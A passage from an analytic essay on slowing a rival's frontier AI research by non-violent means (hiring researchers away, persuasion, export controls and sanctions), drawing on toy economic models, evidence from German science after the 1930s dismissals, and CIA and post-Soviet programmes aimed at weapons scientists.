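# Slowing a rival's frontier AI research without force: hiring researchers away, persuading them to stop, and economic sanctions

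## What it means to slow a rival AI programme without force

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the research that produces them. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, do nearly all of that research, and their governments increasingly treat it as a source of national power. A state or company that fears what a competitor is about to build may try to slow it down by force, through sabotage, destructive cyberattack, killing or military strikes. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable such projects, rests largely on force. Slowing a rival without force means doing so without damaging property or injuring or threatening people. A state or company can hire away the rival's researchers, change what researchers are willing or proud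 to work on, or use economic sanctions to cut the rival off from chips, money and markets.

Hiring researchers away, persuading them to stop, and imposing economic sanctions can each delay a rival's AI programme, meaning that it takes longer to reach a given result than it would have without the outside action. The length of the delay depends on which input the action takes away and how badly the programme needs it.

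### What a frontier programme consumes

A frontier programme needs researchers, compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models, mostly from specialised chips), data, and the money to pay for all three. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, pieced together what several developers spent in 2025. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion: $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, $2.7 billion on compute to run models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Z.ai, a much smaller Chinese developer, spent $312 million in the first half of the year, including $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. Spending has since risen sharply. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

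Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final runs behind released models took about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. So most research compute goes towards finding out what works. This matters for anyone trying to slow a programme, because a competitor that learns what works from somebody else can avoid much of that spending.

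Talent poaching, hiring people away from a rival, reduces the rival's research labour. It also removes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and that papers and code do not contain. Persuasion also affects labour, but the people it reaches may leave the field, move to safety research, or stay in their jobs and refuse certain projects. No method affects data very directly. The closest is blocking distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one.

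Economic sanctions are limits on trade, finance or investment that a state imposes to change a target's conduct or weaken it. People often confuse the different kinds. Suppose the United States wants to restrict a Chinese AI developer. An export control would require a licence to ship advanced chips to the developer, which would reduce its compute. A financial sanction would freeze the developer's American assets and forbid American banks and investors to deal with it, which would reduce its funding. With a secondary sanction, the United States would threaten to cut off a bank in a third country from the dollar system if it kept serving the developer, even though the bank had broken no law of its own country. The bank would have to choose between the developer's business and access to dollars, so secondary sanctions work best for a state whose currency and markets everyone needs.

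### Slowing one rival, or slowing the frontier

An actor worried about one particular rival cares about the lead, meaning how much sooner one programme reaches a result than another, while an actor worried about the technology itself cares about when anybody first reaches it. Slowing a rival can serve the first aim without serving the second. If the second-placed programme is delayed by a year, the leader's margin grows by a year, but the leader still reaches the result on the same date.

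The AI governance literature describes a "rival AI deployment problem", in which an actor has convincing evidence that a rival is more than 75% likely to be able to deploy advanced AI within two years, and expects the deployment to threaten its values or interests. The actor can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment on when and how the rival will use the system, or threaten coercion, starting with sanctions and escalating to clandestine operations and military strikes. Acquiescence avoids a conflict but lets the rival choose its own safety precautions. An agreement fails unless each side can check that the other is keeping it, perhaps by monitoring chips and research staff. Coercion doesn't require the rival's consent, but it can escalate further than either side intended, and it is more likely to delay a determined state's project than to end it.

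Poaching and persuasion fit awkwardly into that scheme. The actor moves alone, as in coercion, but makes no threat or demand. A state can impose sanctions either to extract a concession or to deny the rival an input. Sanctions meant to extract a concession succeed when the rival gives in and the state lifts them, while those meant to deny an input work only as long as they stay in place.

The standard text on the second worry is Grace (2022), *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Katja Grace objected that people who feared extinction from AI put great effort into making it safe but treated slowing it as either hopeless or extreme. Grace counted three things as slowing: slower AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Most of the means on Grace's list are mundane. Researchers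 can decline to advance the field, funders can move their money, laboratories can publish less of what helps other laboratories, and governments can regulate the production and trade of compute. Grace also pointed out that societies regularly hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, out of caution or distaste.

The obvious objection is that a slower side loses the race. Grace answered with some simple games. In a plain arms race, each side gives up one unit to build, and the side that builds more takes the other's ten, so building is always the better move. In another version, any building at all carries a 50% chance of destroying what everyone has. A player who builds alone can then expect to lose one unit, while a player who abstains as the other builds can expect to lose ten. If both build, each can expect to lose six, and if neither does, nobody loses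 anything. The best move is then to copy the other side, and two players who can communicate have good reason to abstain together. Grace said the numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of aim depends on where the danger lies. Someone who thinks the danger depends on who wins will want to slow the rival, while someone who thinks AI itself is the danger gains little from a wider lead unless the leader uses it to be careful.

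A harder objection, which Grace took from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that appeals for restraint may slow only those who listen, such as the United States and the more careful companies, while the rest continue. Grace replied that foreign researchers and governments don't want to die any more than American ones do, and that people in other countries can make the same case there. That reply is reasonable, but it means that a slowdown depends on persuasion working in several places at once.

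*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of three laboratories racing to develop AI. In its baseline scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of compute that goes to capability research would stretch this to 69 months. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. The figures describe a scenario and are not estimates, but restraint at one company, whether chosen or imposed, would probably delay the frontier only until the next company reaches it.

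Grace allowed that huge efforts might delay the whole frontier by only a couple of years, but thought that even one year could matter, since safety research continues, governments change and public opinion can move fast. Grace also took seriously the case for going faster now, such as the argument that safety research may go better when researchers have more advanced systems to study, and did not settle the question.

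### An illustrative model of delay

A toy model helps with the sizes. Let

research speed = L^0.4 × C^0.6

where L is research labour and C is compute, each measured against what the programme has today. Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. With these exponents, losing 1% of labour slows research by about 0.4%, and losing 1% of compute slows it by about 0.6%. The numbers are illustrative.

If a 24-month project loses 10% of its labour for good, its speed falls to 0.9^0.4, or 96% of what it was, and it takes about 25 months. If the programme replaces those people after a year, the delay is only about two weeks. Halving compute for good causes a much longer delay, because speed falls to 0.5^0.6, or 66%, and the project takes about 36 months. Even if the compute comes back after a year, the project finishes about four months late.

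Cost shares are a rough guide to the exponents, 0.4 for staff and 0.6 for compute, because in a model of this form a company that spends its budget efficiently spends on each input in proportion to its exponent. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff at 29–49% of the cost of developing several frontier models if equity pay is included, and at 19–33% if it is not. Newer evidence points to a lower share. Staff made up 28% of what Z.ai spent on staff and research compute together. A forecast from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses the same Cobb-Douglas form and sets labour's share between 0.12 and 0.35, based on what its author calls educated guesses. With that range, permanently losing a tenth of the staff delays the 24-month project by between nine days and four weeks, and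 halving its compute stretches it to between 38 and 44 months. Using 0.4 therefore gives a generous estimate of how much a rival can be slowed by taking its staff.

The formula also assumes that a programme short of one input can partly make do with more of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when two inputs work only in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and above 1 when either replaces the other easily. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate it from how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute replace each other easily. But experiments need more compute as models grow, and when they instead measured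 compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, the estimate dropped to about zero. The data don't show which measure is right, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, took 0.61 as a baseline for how well research tasks replace one another, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

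The table keeps the 40:60 weights and shows how many months the 24-month project needs under each assumption.

| Permanent change | Fixed proportions (0) | Weak substitution (0.61) | Cobb-Douglas (1) | Easy substitution (2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of labour lost | 27 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Compute halved | 48 | 38 | 36 | 35 |
| Compute cut by 90% | 240 | 135 | 96 | 64 |

The dispute matters a great deal for deep cuts, but hardly matters for modest losses unless the true value is near zero. The figures in the fixed-proportions column also depend on the programme starting with labour and compute in exact balance. If chips are already scarce and researchers queue for them, losing a tenth of the researchers does not slow the programme. By the same logic, once an export control has halved a rival's compute, poaching has no further effect until half of its researchers have left, so the two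 measures together may slow the programme no more than one would alone.

The toy model's worst fault, though, is that it holds its inputs constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, or doubled every six months. Suppose a rival's compute grows at that rate and a control keeps it at half of what it would otherwise be. The rival always has the compute it would otherwise have had six months earlier, so the delay cannot exceed six months. A project that would have taken 24 months takes about 29 rather than 36. Gan found the same effect. When a laboratory halves the share of compute it gives to research, the 18-month passage lengthens only to 22.1 months, because the stock of compute keeps growing.

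A control that slows the growth of compute causes a longer delay the more ambitious the project is. If the rival's compute doubles every year instead of every six months, the same project takes about 33 months, and more ambitious projects are delayed further. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies this reasoning to METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that an AI model completes with 50% reliability. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The forecast treats compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so it leaves out any acceleration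 from AI doing a growing share of the research.

Labour grows as well. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff at leading laboratories have multiplied about 2.3 times a year. A company hiring at that pace refills a 10% gap in headcount in about six weeks, though not necessarily with people of equal skill. Treating labour as a single number implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli rejects that as implausible. Losing the few people who know how to make a large training run work could slow a programme more than their headcount suggests, but the formula doesn't measure how much more.

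Poaching a rival's researchers can help a laboratory gain a lead while also bringing the frontier forward. Suppose two equal laboratories are each 24 months from the same result, and one hires away a tenth of the other's researchers. The loser now needs 25 months and the hirer 23. The hirer gains a two-month lead, but the frontier arrives a month earlier than if nobody had moved. If the same researchers had left AI altogether, the lead would have been one month and the frontier would have arrived on its original date, because the other laboratory would still have needed 24 months.

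### Yardsticks for comparing cases

Comparing methods as different as a salary offer and a chip embargo requires common measures. Seven measures cover most of what an actor would want to know: the size of the delay, the speed of onset, withdrawal, recovery, the burden on the actor, the rival's countermeasures, and the risk of escalation.

The size of a delay can only be estimated, because nobody can observe when the programme would have reached the same point without interference. Its importance depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A one-month delay is a quarter of a lead that size, but it matters little against a rival three years behind.

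How quickly a method takes effect matters because an actor who acts late needs quick results. A researcher's resignation takes effect within weeks. A ban on chip sales leaves the installed chips running, so it slows the rival only as its needs outgrow its stock. In both cases the public sees the effect late, because companies use the compute for a model months before anyone outside can use the model. For this reason, Denain and Wu matched each company's research spending to models released a quarter later.

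A measure can be reversible in two senses. The actor can stop applying it (withdrawal), and the target can regain the ground it lost (recovery). Either can happen without the other. A government can lift an export control quickly, but the rival does not get back the experiments it never ran. A company can stop poaching researchers at any time, but most of those it has hired will stay. Whether recovery is desirable depends on the purpose. A state that uses sanctions to bargain needs the rival to believe that relief will come and will be worth having. A state that wants lasting denial hopes the rival will not recover, but the rival may do so anyway by building its own supply while the sanctions are still in force.

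Slowing a rival can require the actor to pay salaries, reduce its chip companies' sales, and lose it goodwill among the scientists and allies whose help it needs. How long the slowdown lasts depends on the rival's countermeasures. A rival can raise pay, smuggle chips or rent them abroad, develop substitutes, or impose an exit restriction, a rule that stops its own citizens from travelling or emigrating. It can also copy other companies' work. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for distillation. Denain and Wu suggest that such copying may let a lagging company use a smaller share of its compute for experiments, though their evidence covers only three companies and Z.ai does not fit the pattern. If they are right, a follower is harder to slow than a leader, because it can keep drawing on the leader's research.

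Escalation is the least measurable of the seven. A rival may respond with its own export controls or recruiters, which may be tolerable. The greater risk is that a soft measure fails visibly and the actor feels obliged to try a harsher one because it has already declared the rival's programme unacceptable.

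## German science after the dismissals of the 1930s and the bombing of the 1940s

Cost shares give only a rough idea of how far a research programme depends on its people and how far on its equipment. A proper test would take scientists away from some laboratories and equipment from others, for reasons unrelated to their performance, and then follow all the laboratories for decades. German and Austrian universities went through something close to this. The Nazi government drove out many of their scientists from 1933, and Allied bombers destroyed many of their buildings during the Second World War. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, the economist Fabian Waldinger (2016) used the two events to measure how each kind of loss affected research.

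### Two losses in one university system

Waldinger collected data on the scientists in German and Austrian physics, chemistry and mathematics departments at seven dates between 1926 and 1980. The data contain more than 10,000 observations, with each scientist counted once for every date at which they were in post. Waldinger measured a department's output by its scientists' publications.

Two months after taking power, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities, and it later did the same in Austria. *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), Waldinger's earlier summary of the findings, puts the loss at about 15% of all scientists, including Albert Einstein, Max Born, Erwin Schrödinger and Fritz Haber. Losses varied widely between departments because some had employed many Jewish scientists and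 others none. Bombing later wrecked university buildings in some cities and left those in others intact.

It is usually hard to tell what makes a department productive, because good scientists look for jobs in good departments, and good departments attract money for buildings and equipment. Talent, facilities and output therefore tend to rise and fall together. The dismissals and the bombing make it possible to separate the effects of talent and facilities. Officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, whatever the state of their department, and whether a bomb hit a chemistry building had little to do with the quality of the chemistry. The departments that suffered dismissals were not typical, since they had employed some of the best scientists of the time. Waldinger's method allows for this because it compares the change in output at departments that suffered a loss with the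 change at those that did not. The method works as long as output in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05.

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ from one another, so a drop of 0.2 standard deviations is not a 20% fall. If the average department published 20 papers and the standard deviation was 15 (invented figures), a drop of 0.2 would be three papers, or 15% of the average department's output, and a drop of 0.05 would be less than one paper. Neither drop is dramatic for a single year. If departments' output followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a drop of 0.05 would take it to the 48th.

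The dismissals did longer-lasting damage than the bombing. Departments that had lost scientists were still producing less almost 50 years later, whereas the bombed ones had caught up by 1961. According to *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023), the bombed departments were even doing slightly better than the others by 1970, probably because rebuilding had given them more modern facilities. The damage from the dismissals was not reversed even though the regime that ordered them collapsed in 1945 and the universities were then free to hire whom they liked.

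The first data after the bombing are from 1950, five years after the war ended, and by then universities had had time to clear rubble, patch roofs and borrow rooms. Bombing had cut university output by about 5% as of that year. Its effect in 1944 or 1946 is unknown but was presumably larger. The finding that buildings mattered a quarter as much as people therefore compares the dismissals with a bombing loss that departments had already partly repaired.

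### Why the dismissals did lasting damage

Universities could replace the professors they lost, but Waldinger argues that the gap lasted half a century because successful scientists want to work where other successful scientists are. A department that had lost its stars therefore hired weaker people than it would otherwise have done, and those people in turn attracted weaker successors. Losing star scientists cut output far more than losing ordinary ones, both because of the papers the stars would have written and because of this effect on later hiring.

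Suppose a department falls behind in quality, and each decade's appointments carry over the same fraction of the shortfall. After five decades, only 3% of the shortfall remains if that fraction is half, compared with 59% if it is nine-tenths. These fractions are hypothetical, but a gap that is still visible after almost 50 years suggests that the real one is much nearer to nine-tenths than to half.

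The dismissals also damaged the next generation of scientists. Ganguli and Waldinger recount that doctoral students in departments that lost strong mathematicians had worse careers. Emigrants also drew others from their professional networks to follow them abroad, and few academics who flee war or persecution return when it ends.

German science as a whole may have fallen behind by less than the department figures suggest, because Waldinger compared departments with one another. If a gifted young physicist of the 1950s joined an unscathed department rather than a depleted one, the gap between the two widened, but the country lost nothing. Such moves could explain some of the gap's persistence. This matters to anyone who wants to slow a rival, because a company can fall permanently behind its domestic competitors while the country's programme continues at nearly the same speed.

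### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine's universities lost both researchers and buildings after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, as Germany's had in the 1930s and 1940s. Ganguli and Waldinger found that scientists at the 100 highest-ranked Ukrainian universities published 8,709 papers in 2021 and 7,857 in 2022, a fall of about 10%. They used news reports to identify 22 of the 100 as having suffered fairly substantial damage. Output fell at those 22, but no more than at the others.

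The number of scientists who left is much less certain. Of 535 leading researchers at these universities, 5.4% published a paper under a foreign affiliation in 2022 or 2023. Ukraine's science ministry estimated that 10% of all researchers had gone abroad, and in one survey the figure was almost 19%. The count of affiliations misses anyone who emigrated but kept publishing under a Ukrainian address, as many did. Emigration was also low because Ukraine, under martial law, barred men between 18 and 60 from leaving. This probably kept many scientists in the country, though not necessarily working in research.

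Ganguli and Waldinger concluded that the loss of people was the main cause of the decline, which would fit the German pattern, but the evidence for this is thin. They reached this conclusion mostly by elimination, since damaged universities did no worse than undamaged ones. They did not show that the universities that lost the most people declined the most. As they acknowledged, papers also take a long time to appear, so many of those published in 2022 reported work from before the invasion. Comparing damaged with undamaged universities also cannot detect the effect of power cuts, which stop experiments in both. By January 2023 the war had reportedly damaged 40% of Ukraine's energy system.

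Even if they are right, "loss of people" in wartime includes scientists who joined the army, fled to another part of the country, died, or were too exhausted and frightened to work well. Only emigration resembles hiring a rival's researchers away.

The war in Ukraine also cut scientists off from each other. Among the papers that Ukrainians wrote with foreign colleagues, the share with a Russian co-author fell by more than 40% in a year. An earlier break, during and after the First World War, suggests that this can harm research on both sides. Allied scientists boycotted those of Germany and its partners, shutting them out of conferences, and journals crossed between the two camps only after long delays. In both camps, the scientists who had relied most on work from the other side became much less productive.

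### Equipment that money cannot replace

The finding that research recovers quickly from physical destruction does not always hold. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied about 100 fires, floods, crimes and other disasters that struck laboratories in Europe and North America without killing or injuring anyone. They matched each of the 244 affected laboratory heads with a similar scientist at a comparable institution. After a disaster, the affected scientists published 16% fewer papers on average than their counterparts, with no sign of recovery even 20 years later.

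Scientists who lost only generic equipment, meaning anything a supplier sells, suffered for two years at most. The lasting harm came from losing things scientists had made themselves, such as instruments of their own design or specially bred animals. In 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, destroyed equipment and material worth an estimated $4 million. One affected scientist said the worst loss was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

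Baruffaldi and Gaessler reconcile this with the German result by pointing out that they followed individuals while Waldinger followed departments. A department can renovate its buildings or replace a scientist whose life's work has burned, so its output recovers even though that scientist's does not. They also found that people in older laboratories tended to recover by changing their line of research, perhaps because the disaster freed them to leave a topic that was yielding fewer new results.

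By their definition AI chips are generic, because a supplier sells them. An AI company makes its trained models, datasets and internal software itself, but it can keep copies of all of them in several places. A fire or missile that destroyed a data centre would therefore destroy mostly what money can replace, so the programme ought to recover as the bombed universities did, provided that it can pay and somebody will sell. An export control takes away the willing seller. The bombed German departments could buy what they needed when they rebuilt, so their rapid recovery is poor evidence that an AI programme would recover quickly from a ban on chip sales.

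### From university departments to AI companies

Waldinger's result is uncertain support for poaching researchers and leaving the hardware alone. Waldinger gave the main reason for caution in 2012: science has come to rely much more on expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators, so it is "not entirely clear" how far the findings can guide policy today. AI researchers can't run experiments without compute, while a mathematician in 1933 needed a library and a blackboard. Even in physics and chemistry, the share of buildings destroyed is a loose measure of lost research capacity, because a chemist could often move to a bench somewhere else.

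In the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula, the four-to-one ratio of the German short-run effects corresponds roughly to weights of 0.8 for labour and 0.2 for capital, whereas 0.4 and 0.6 suit an AI company better. With the German weights, permanently losing a tenth of its researchers would lengthen the 24-month project to about 26 months instead of 25, and permanently losing half of its compute would lengthen it to under 28 months instead of 36. Applying the German ratio to AI would therefore double the expected delay from poaching and cut the expected delay from a compute shortage by more than two-thirds.

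The German losses also had a cause that a rival could not reproduce by recruiting. The state expelled its own scientists within a few years and barred universities from replacing them with anyone of the same ancestry or politics. Departments could not make counter-offers, and the persecution had depleted the pool they hired from. An AI company that loses ten people to a competitor can raise pay, promote from within, and hire from the same competitor a month later. The German figures therefore probably overstate what poaching can do. But the dismissals took junior assistants along with Nobel laureates, while a recruiter can target the few people others want to work with. If AI researchers follow stars as physicists did, which seems the part of the German story most likely to apply to AI, hiring a few well-chosen people could do more harm per person than the average dismissal did.

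Publishing papers also differs from making progress on a single project. When one professor leaves a university department, the others can go on writing their own papers, but the steps of a large project depend on one another. Losing the only person who can get past a particular obstacle may halt the project for a while, but losing someone whose work three colleagues can cover may not delay it at all. A count of papers averages over such cases.

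Waldinger's last four dates are 1950, 1961, 1970 and 1980, so a department could have lost three years of work after 1950 and made them up before 1961 without the loss appearing in the figures. Three years is nine times the recent gap between the best closed and open-weight AI models. The German record is strong evidence about how an institution fares over the decades after losing its best people, but it contains almost no evidence about the first year, which would decide a close race.

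## Two programmes to draw weapons scientists away: Iran and the former Soviet Union

Unlike the Nazi expulsion of scientists, two later American efforts were intended to slow weapons research. From 2005 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) encouraged Iranian nuclear specialists to defect, so that Iran would lose them. From the 1990s the United States and its partners paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that countries such as Iran would not gain them. In both cases, as in ordinary recruitment, outsiders made offers that the scientists were free to refuse.

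### How the CIA recruited Iranian scientists

The CIA had encouraged foreign officials to defect since the height of the Cold War, mostly to get information from them. But its "Brain Drain" programme was mainly meant to weaken Iran's nuclear programme by taking people out of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA has recruited Iranians to defect*, which revealed the effort in December 2007. The agency listed dozens of possible defectors, chosen by how much their departure would do to slow or stop the work. That approach makes sense only if a few people hold much of the know-how, and American officials seem to have thought that this was still true of Iran.

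The White House and the CIA disagreed about how widely to recruit. The National Security Council wanted word to spread through Iranian networks that the United States would help officials leave. The CIA wanted to approach only a few people, because a broad campaign would alert Iran's intelligence service. The CIA already assumed that Iran was watching its key specialists and that some apparent defectors might be decoys. CIA officers worked through contacts inside Iran, often with three intermediaries between the agency and the target, and vetted each intermediary first.

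Daniel Golden's *Spy Schools* (2017), a book about espionage at universities, describes how the CIA staged scientific conferences abroad so that it could approach Iranian nuclear scientists outside Iran. For each conference, the agency chose a scientist in consultation with Israel. A businessman then gave a respected research institute between $500,000 and $2 million of CIA money to hold a conference in that scientist's field. The topic had to have civilian uses, so that Iran had a reason to send someone. The institute did not know where the money came from. The businessman knew that the CIA was involved but not why, and the agency never used the same businessman twice.

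Iran sent its scientists to conferences with guards, so a CIA officer posing as a student, consultant or exhibitor had to catch the target alone. In one case, kitchen staff working for the CIA poisoned the guards' meal, giving them diarrhoea and vomiting. In another, an officer knocked on a scientist's hotel door while the guards slept and told the scientist to pick up the ice bucket as an excuse for being awake. That operation had taken months to prepare and had nearly failed because the scientist's superiors would not pay an extra $75 for the conference hotel, so the scientist had moved to a different one.

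The agency offered to resettle the scientist, spouse and children in the United States, support them financially over the long term, and pay for the children's university education. Some recruits wanted more. One centrifuge engineer agreed to defect only if he could take a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The CIA had brought him out without diplomas or transcripts, so MIT professors examined him orally, and he eventually earned the degree. This account comes from a former intelligence officer. MIT administrators told Golden that they knew nothing of it, but two academics, one at MIT, confirmed important parts.

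### How much the defections slowed Iran

By the end of 2007, after more than two years, fewer than six well-placed Iranians had defected. They came from the middle and upper tiers of the nuclear programme, but none was essential to it. A former official who had worked on the operation told the Los Angeles Times that Iran had replacements for them, as any country would, but added, "But we did slow the program." The former officer who spoke to Golden also thought enough scientists had left to hinder Iran. Neither said by how much, and both had been close enough to the operation to have reason to make it look worthwhile.

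It is also unclear how much weapons work Brain Drain could have slowed. Days before the newspaper's report, US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003, two years before the programme began. Iran was still developing civilian nuclear technology that could help it make a bomb, so the defections probably affected uranium enrichment and related work rather than weapon design.

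Judged by headcount alone, the delay would be very small. If Iran had 500 specialists of similar rank and five left for good, a two-year project would finish about three days late under the illustrative Cobb-Douglas formula with a weight of 0.4 for labour. With the weight of 0.8 that roughly fits the German universities, it would finish six days late. The delay would reach months only if the five were far harder to replace than their colleagues. The CIA chose targets who would be that hard to replace, but the former official's remark about replacements suggests that the people who came were not. When another Iranian reportedly defected a few years later, Paul Pillar, a retired CIA officer, warned AFP against assuming that any one person makes much difference.

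Defections could also slow a programme by provoking precautions. Iran let its nuclear scientists attend conferences partly so that they could keep up with research and meet suppliers of advanced technology. If it responded to defections by keeping scientists at home, it would lose some of that contact, which would affect everyone who stayed. None of the officials who claimed success gave evidence of this effect.

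### "Defect or die"

In 2026 the reporter David Kirkpatrick published a much darker account in the New Yorker, *He Helped Stop Iran from Getting the Bomb*. His main source was Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer who had recruited Iranian scientists. *An Astounding Tale of CIA Ops Against Iran*, a review of the article in the intelligence news outlet SpyTalk, quotes Kirkpatrick as attributing Chalker's success to the "existential offer: defect or die". Iranian scientists knew that Israel was killing their colleagues. Three-quarters of the many scientists Chalker approached agreed to cooperate.

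One of Chalker's colleagues saw the offer as almost humanitarian, because it gave people already in danger a way out. That defence works only if refusing the offer did not increase the danger. American law forbids the CIA to carry out assassinations, but by Kirkpatrick's account the agency passed names to Israel and did not much concern itself with what happened next. If those names included scientists who had turned the CIA down, its officers were recruiting with a death threat that another country would carry out. Such recruitment is a use of force, even though the scientist leaves voluntarily and later draws a pension. Poisoning the guards was also a use of force, on a much smaller scale.

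Chalker had reasons to embellish. Press reports about his later work connected with Qatar, and a lawsuit by the political donor Elliott Broidy, had damaged his reputation, and he told Kirkpatrick he wanted to repair it. He also said his work had prevented Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. SpyTalk suspected that he hoped for new clients too, but judged that Kirkpatrick had corroborated the main points with other sources and corrected some exaggerations. The evidence that scientists who refused were then killed is weaker. Chalker was confident that they were, but he could not name any Iranian scientist whom Americans had killed.

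The threat makes the acceptance rate a poor guide to ordinary recruitment. Three-quarters of people may agree to leave their country when they believe staying could get them killed, but an AI company that offers only money and interesting work should expect a much lower rate.

Chalker's rate is also hard to reconcile with the count from 2007. If everyone who agreed had left Iran, five defectors would mean only about seven approaches, too few to call "many". Later recruits may explain some of the difference, as may the people who agreed to cooperate but never left.

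### What the recruits knew

One recruit had the code name Ejection. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news outlet that summarised Kirkpatrick's article, Ejection at first suspected that Chalker worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. He changed his mind after a chance meeting in Iran with another defector's relative, who confirmed that the recruits were alive and safe in America. CIA headquarters then asked for him to return to Iran instead of coming to the United States as planned, because he had access to Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium underground.

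A spy who stays in a programme also keeps contributing to it. The people whose departure would most hurt a programme often know the most about it, so they are also the most useful sources if they stay. Bruce Riedel, another retired CIA officer, told AFP that the agency typically asks people who volunteer to defect to remain in place and keep reporting. Brain Drain began as an attempt to remove people, but at least in Ejection's case the CIA decided it preferred the information.

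That information seems to have been valuable. Gary Samore, who worked on the 2015 nuclear agreement in the Obama administration, said negotiators were confident the agreement would cover all of Iran's enrichment because the CIA knew the programme so thoroughly, in places down to the blueprints. He could not trace any particular item to a defector. Hvylya also credits the defectors' intelligence with contributing to the Stuxnet cyberattack and the American air strikes of 2025. The Pentagon drew on what the defectors knew to build life-size underground copies of Iranian facilities, matching even the thickness of the walls, and the air force used them to plan its bombing raids.

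The recruits' knowledge therefore probably delayed Iran more than their absence did. But the United States could use that knowledge to delay Iran only by negotiating, sabotaging or bombing. An actor that rules out force and has no negotiations under way would get much less from the same recruits, apart from whatever it could learn for its own programme.

### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to do something else

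Iran was also one of the countries that Western governments feared would hire Soviet weapons scientists. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, state funding for Russian science fell by 75% in three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* (2004). By 1999 Russia had about half as many researchers as in Soviet times. In 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of Russia's second-largest nuclear research centre, took his own life. His staff had not been paid for more than five months and were "close to starvation", according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars.

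The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center in 1992, and it began work in Moscow in 1994. Teams of scientists competed for its grants by proposing civilian projects, and each team had to include some weapons researchers. The centre also paid for travel, training and help with patents. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball, 2008) puts its total funding by the end of 2007 at $785 million, for 2,578 projects involving 69,218 people. That is about $11,000 per person over 13 years.

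The centre supported scientists in their own country and institutes instead of hiring them away, which made them less available to other countries. A state starting a weapons programme without experienced designers must work out for itself much of the tacit knowledge they would have brought. If the centre delayed any weapons programmes, they were in countries that had never employed these scientists.

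In 1996 the US National Academies judged the centre successful and inexpensive. But they warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the American atomic bomb, could still do serious damage. They would not have to emigrate, since scientists can pass on information while travelling or over the internet.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 25% of 1,000 weapons scientists are willing to work for a hostile state, and that each of those has a 1% chance of doing so. On average 2.5 will go, and the chance that at least one goes is 92%. If grants cut the willing share to 12%, the average falls by about half, to 1.2, but the chance that at least one goes falls only to 70%. Paying scientists to stay away can therefore work quite well against a rival that needs many of them, but do little against one that needs only a single secret.

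Few former Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for countries of concern. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reported that few Russian weapons specialists had sold secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to look for better-paid work. The evidence on biological weapons is patchier. *Bioweapons from Russia*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a Pentagon adviser's figure of about 300 emigrants from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, and adds that nobody knows how many went to countries of concern. It also describes Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director at Obolensk, who was desperate for work in 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. A year later he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic, and reportedly got no response. A shortage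 of buyers, as well as the grants, may therefore help explain why so few cases are known.

### A survey of 602 Russian scientists

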